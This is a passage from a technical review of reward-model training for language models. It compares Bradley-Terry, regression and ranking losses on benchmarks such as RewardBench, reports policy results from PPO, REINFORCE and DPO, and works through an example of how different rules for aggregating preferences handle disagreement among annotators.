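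$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m_s), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m_s\log\sigma(d)$$

The scaled loss, which is new in this study, is equivalent to showing the model a "much better" pair three times. Suppose annotators judged the winner much better, and the model scores it 1 point above the loser. The standard Bradley-Terry loss is then 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss is highest because it treats the preference strength, here 3, as the number of reward points the gap should exceed.

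All the models in the table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
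| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 85.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model are 0.3 points apart, and the standard error of each score is about half a point, so they are tied. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the regression models could also learn from pairs where annotators had no clear preference, which the Bradley-Terry models had to leave out.

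Training on ratings first and comparisons second did better than either alone. The reverse order gave 92.2, worse than ratings alone. Replacing the comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings gave 92.9, so the improvement seems to come from the information in the new labels and not from the change of loss. The last row uses ExPO, which extends the change in the weights during the second stage by about half. The resulting score of 94.1 was the highest of more than 140 models on RewardBench in October 2024.

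These scores are probably a little too high, because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench both to choose which of several saved versions of each model to report and to set the weights for the five attributes. Forty-two of their prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt, but removing those prompts lowered the 93.7 score only to 93.3.

The second stage, training on comparisons, also has a drawback that the table doesn't show, which is that it removes the fixed zero supplied by the ratings. A regression model's output usually stays between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The combined model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

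### The policy trained on the combined model

Wang and colleagues used the 94.1 model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. Their version of REINFORCE samples four responses per prompt and compares each with the average of the other three. For four responses with mean reward $\bar r$, this gives

$$r_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j = \frac{4}{3}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

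which is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, apart from a constant factor. They also trained the model with DPO on the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the results. Arena Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which the judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
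|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model, yet their Arena Hard scores differ by 26 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO was less stable because it trains a network to predict its baseline. REINFORCE also learned from four times as many responses at each step. The REINFORCE model's answers were 27 per cent longer than the original model's, which may have raised its Arena Hard score, but its AlpacaEval score, which is adjusted for length, also rose a lot. Scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and coding hardly changed.

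With the regular DPO loss, training on the collected preferences gave 40.4 on AlpacaEval and 52.8 on Arena Hard, while training on pairs derived from the ratings gave 32.6 and 47.7. For methods that need pairs, it seems worth asking annotators for a direct preference even if they have already rated both responses. The study does not compare a policy trained on the regression model from the first table with one trained on the Bradley-Terry model, so it is unknown whether these two models, which tied on RewardBench, would produce equally good policies.

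### SteerLM 2.0, DPO and PPO

The earlier *HelpSteer2* study is the closest thing to a direct comparison between attribute conditioning and a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with several methods, using a reward model that predicts all five attributes. SteerLM 2.0, which trains the policy towards responses whose predicted ratings match a request, used the ratings separately. PPO used the weighted sum

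$$0.65\times\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\times\text{correctness} + 0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

with weights chosen to separate good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. Iterative DPO used the same sum to pick the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. Ordinary DPO used pairs derived from the human helpfulness ratings.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena Hard |
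|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scores highest on MT-Bench, DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval. Most of the gaps are small. On Arena Hard the 95 per cent intervals extend more than two points either way, and on AlpacaEval the standard error is about 1.4. The researchers used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so it is the least independent measure among the four tests.

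The largest difference is PPO's drop on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy got worse at multiple-choice questions because PPO training included few of them. They credit SteerLM 2.0's MT-Bench score to training on ten similar responses to each prompt, which shows the model small differences in how well a response meets a prompt's requirements. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either. The methods also used different prompts, with PPO using those from HelpSteer2 and SteerLM 2.0 using 20,000 from the fine-tuning data.

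The table provides little evidence about conflicting objectives, because helpfulness and correctness are almost perfectly correlated in this dataset. Multiplying each weight by the attribute's standard deviation gives 0.83 for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence, so the weighted sum mostly measures a single quality. Comparing balancing rules would require attributes that conflict.

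The quality of the fine-tuning data mattered more than the choice of method. Plain fine-tuning scored only 6.75 on MT-Bench when it used the volunteer-written Open Assistant data instead of the newer, mostly synthetic set. Adding SteerLM's attribute scores raised that to 7.44, a gain of 0.69, compared with a gain of 0.21 on the newer data. Attribute scores probably help most when the data mix good and bad responses.

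Neither study tests the K-wise likelihood, because both datasets have two responses per prompt, and the K-wise and Bradley-Terry losses are identical when K = 2. The direct tests are still Lee and colleagues' simulation and Katkuri and colleagues' robot experiment, neither of which used a language model as the policy.

### What has replaced these scores

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2-Preference reward model with newer ones. It scored 93.9 on RewardBench and averaged 71.6 over seven benchmarks. Their best model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 97.8 and averaged 88.6. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints their results on one of the seven benchmarks, RM-Bench, with the 8-billion-parameter model in first place.

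The new model uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and its improvement came from the data. It learned from 26 million comparisons that language models had filtered with guidance from human labels, and from some of the discarded comparisons with their labels reversed. A version trained without the reversed comparisons averaged 85.8. Earlier in the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to overtake the best earlier open model. Liu and colleagues also compared several reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, and every version with a modified loss had a lower average than the one with the plain loss, although this comparison covers only one family of models.

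*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. A reward model must find the one good response among four, so guessing gives 25 per cent instead of 50. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The HelpSteer2-Preference model scores 76.7, and the best Skywork model scores 86.5.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some higher-scoring ones produced much worse policies, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. A developer can therefore predict almost nothing about the final policy from a gap of a point or two between loss functions on RewardBench.

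NVIDIA's follow-up, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), changes the labels again by turning annotators' written comments into yes-or-no judgements on principles such as clarity or accuracy. The reward model takes a principle and a response as input and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. This resembles SteerLM's attribute conditioning, except that *RLBFF* conditions the reward model rather than the policy.

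On the same prompts and responses, this model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and a Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5. Part of the lead came from choosing a suitable principle for each part of the benchmark, since the model scored 81.9 with accuracy as the only principle. The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, and its Arena Hard v2 score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the new rewards and to 47.5 with Bradley-Terry rewards. However, the new rewards in that run came from a model that reasons before it judges, which the Bradley-Terry model does not do, so the difference isn't due to the labels alone.

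### One disagreement under every rule

None of these studies shows what the rules do when people want different things, but a small example can. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, C, B and the other 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, so C is everyone's second choice.

Start with a single K-wise fit. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the predicted chances that each response comes first, so that they add up to one. The two observed rankings have probabilities $a\,c/(b+c)$ and $b\,c/(a+c)$. Setting the slope of the expected log-likelihood to zero gives

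$$\frac{0.7}{a} = 1 + \frac{0.3}{1-b}, \qquad \frac{0.3}{b} = 1 + \frac{0.7}{1-a}$$

The solution is $a = 0.522$, $b = 0.122$ and $c = 0.356$. A's reward is therefore $\log(0.522/0.356) = 0.38$ above C's, and C's is 1.07 above B's.

After splitting, A beats C, A beats B and C beats B, each 70 per cent of the time. By symmetry, the fitted rewards are $d$ for A, 0 for C and $-d$ for B. A's predicted wins must match its observed wins, so $\sigma(d)+\sigma(2d) = 1.4$, which gives $d = 0.58$.

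| | Observed | K-wise fit | Pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 70% | 59% | 64% |
| A beats B | 70% | 81% | 76% |
| C beats B | 70% | 75% | 64% |
| A comes first | 70% | 52% | 53% |
| C comes first | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| B comes first | 30% | 12% | 17% |

Neither fit is good. Both give C about a one-in-three chance of coming first, though nobody ranked it first. The K-wise model assigns only 44 per cent of its probability to the two rankings that people gave. More annotators wouldn't help, because the shares would still be 70 and 30 per cent. The two fits would also still differ, because no single Plackett-Luce model can produce this mixture of rankings.

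The K-wise fit puts A's reward closer to C's than the pairwise fit does, because it gives last places more weight than first places and C is never last. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that treats the responses equally, the ideal policy prefers A to C by about 45 to 1 under the K-wise reward and about 320 to 1 under the pairwise reward, so both policies would almost always answer A.

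The balancing rules need a separate reward for each group. Suppose each group values its first choice at 2, its second at 1.2 and its last at 0. These values would have to come from ratings, because each group is unanimous and maximum likelihood on its rankings would push its rewards apart without limit.

| Rule | A | C | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One K-wise fit | 0.38 | 0 | −1.07 | A |
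| One pairwise fit | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | A |
| Sum weighted 70/30 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | A |
| Sum weighted 50/50 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | C |
| Product | 0 | 1.44 | 0 | C |
| Log-sigmoid sum, reference level 1 | −1.63 | −1.20 | −1.63 | C |
| Each reward normalised, weighted 70/30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.46 | A |
| Max-min (lowest group average) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | C |

A max-min policy can also mix its answers, but that doesn't help here. Giving A half the time and B half the time gives each group an average of 1.0, less than the 1.2 from always giving C. The result depends on how much people like C, their second choice. If C's value were above 1.4, the 70/30 sum would choose it too. If it were below 1, max-min would switch to the even mix of A and B, which gives each group its last choice half the time.

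Normalising each reward first does not change the order in this example, because both groups use the same scale. Suppose the second group's ratings ran from 0 to 10, with 10 for B, 6 for C and 0 for A. The 70/30 sum of the raw ratings would then choose B, the minority's favourite. Normalising would remove the difference in scale and choose A, as before. Max-min on the raw ratings would give A 71 per cent of the time and C the rest, because the larger scale makes the second group look better off than it is.

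Attribute conditioning can give different users different answers. Suppose a developer trains a SteerLM model with each group's rating as a separate attribute. Ideally, a request for (2, 0) then produces A, (0, 2) produces B and (1.2, 1.2) produces C. If all users ask for what they want, everyone gets a response worth 2 to them, which no shared answer can achieve. No response fits a request for (2, 2). SteerLM 2.0 would probably produce C more often than A or B, since C misses both targets by 0.8, whereas A and B each miss one target by 2. The original SteerLM has no training examples with those ratings, so its answer is hard to predict. For users who make no request, the developer still has to choose between A and C as the default.

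If the developer instead averages everyone's ratings into one helpfulness score, a request for maximum helpfulness gives A, just like the 70/30 sum. Cleaning the labels as in HelpSteer2-Preference would favour the majority even more. With five annotators per pair, if only the three most similar labels are kept, the larger camp among the five decides the result. The 70 per cent group would then determine about 84 per cent of the labels, and the Bradley-Terry gap between A and C, fitted to that pair alone, would nearly double from 0.85 to 1.64. Dropping outlying labels makes sense when they are mistakes, but here they come from people with different preferences.

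### Which methods work together

Fitting a reward and balancing rewards are separate steps, so a developer can usually combine any method for one with any method for the other. A K-wise reward model outputs one number per response, like a pairwise one, so a developer can combine the outputs of several such models with a weighted sum, a product or max-min. Sargood and colleagues fit the balancing formula itself with the Plackett-Luce loss.

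However, max-min requires the developer to separate the groups before fitting the rewards. If the developer pools the rankings in the example into one reward, max-min maximises only that reward and selects A.

Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the most accurate reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference. However, a product, a log-sigmoid sum and max-min all depend on each reward's zero point, so the model's output would need a new zero point before any of them could use it.

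Max-min and per-reward normalisation can be combined if the max-min step comes first. Normalising within a group of responses gives every reward an average of zero, so the averages no longer show which reward is lowest. The max-min step should therefore use the raw averages to set the weights, and the policy update can then apply those weights to the normalised advantages.

A developer can also train directly on rankings by scoring ten responses with any rule that gives each one a number, sorting them and training on the whole list with PL-DPO. Iterative DPO in HelpSteer2 kept only the best and worst responses. PL-DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a product of positive scores and the sum of their logarithms would train the same policy. Max-min on group averages doesn't fit this scheme directly, because it doesn't give each response a fixed score.

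| Method | Labels needed | Models trained | What the designer chooses | Typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-wise likelihood | Rankings of K responses | Reward model, policy | K, treatment of ties | Labellers don't follow Plackett-Luce | Predicted first and last places don't match the observed ones |
| Pairwise splitting | Rankings or single comparisons | Reward model, policy | Weight of each ranking | Overfitting when pairs from one ranking are scattered across batches | Validation accuracy drops within one pass |
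| SteerLM | Ratings on m attributes | Attribute predictor, policy | Attributes, default request | Policy ignores part of the request | Measured attributes barely move when the request changes |
| Weighted sum | Comparisons or ratings for each reward | Up to m reward models, one policy per set of weights | Weights and units | One reward dominates | Another reward stays flat or falls during training |
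| Product or log-sigmoid sum | As above, plus a fixed zero or reference | Up to m reward models, policy | Zero or reference level | Badly placed zero or reference | Moving it changes which response wins |
| Per-reward normalisation | As for a weighted sum | Up to m reward models, policy | Weights, responses per prompt | Noise in a nearly mastered reward drives updates | The easy reward stays near its maximum while a harder one falls |
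| Max-min | Comparisons or ratings traceable to annotators or groups | m reward models, policy | Groups, common zero and unit | One noisy or badly scaled reward takes over | The same group gets nearly all the weight while the others lose |
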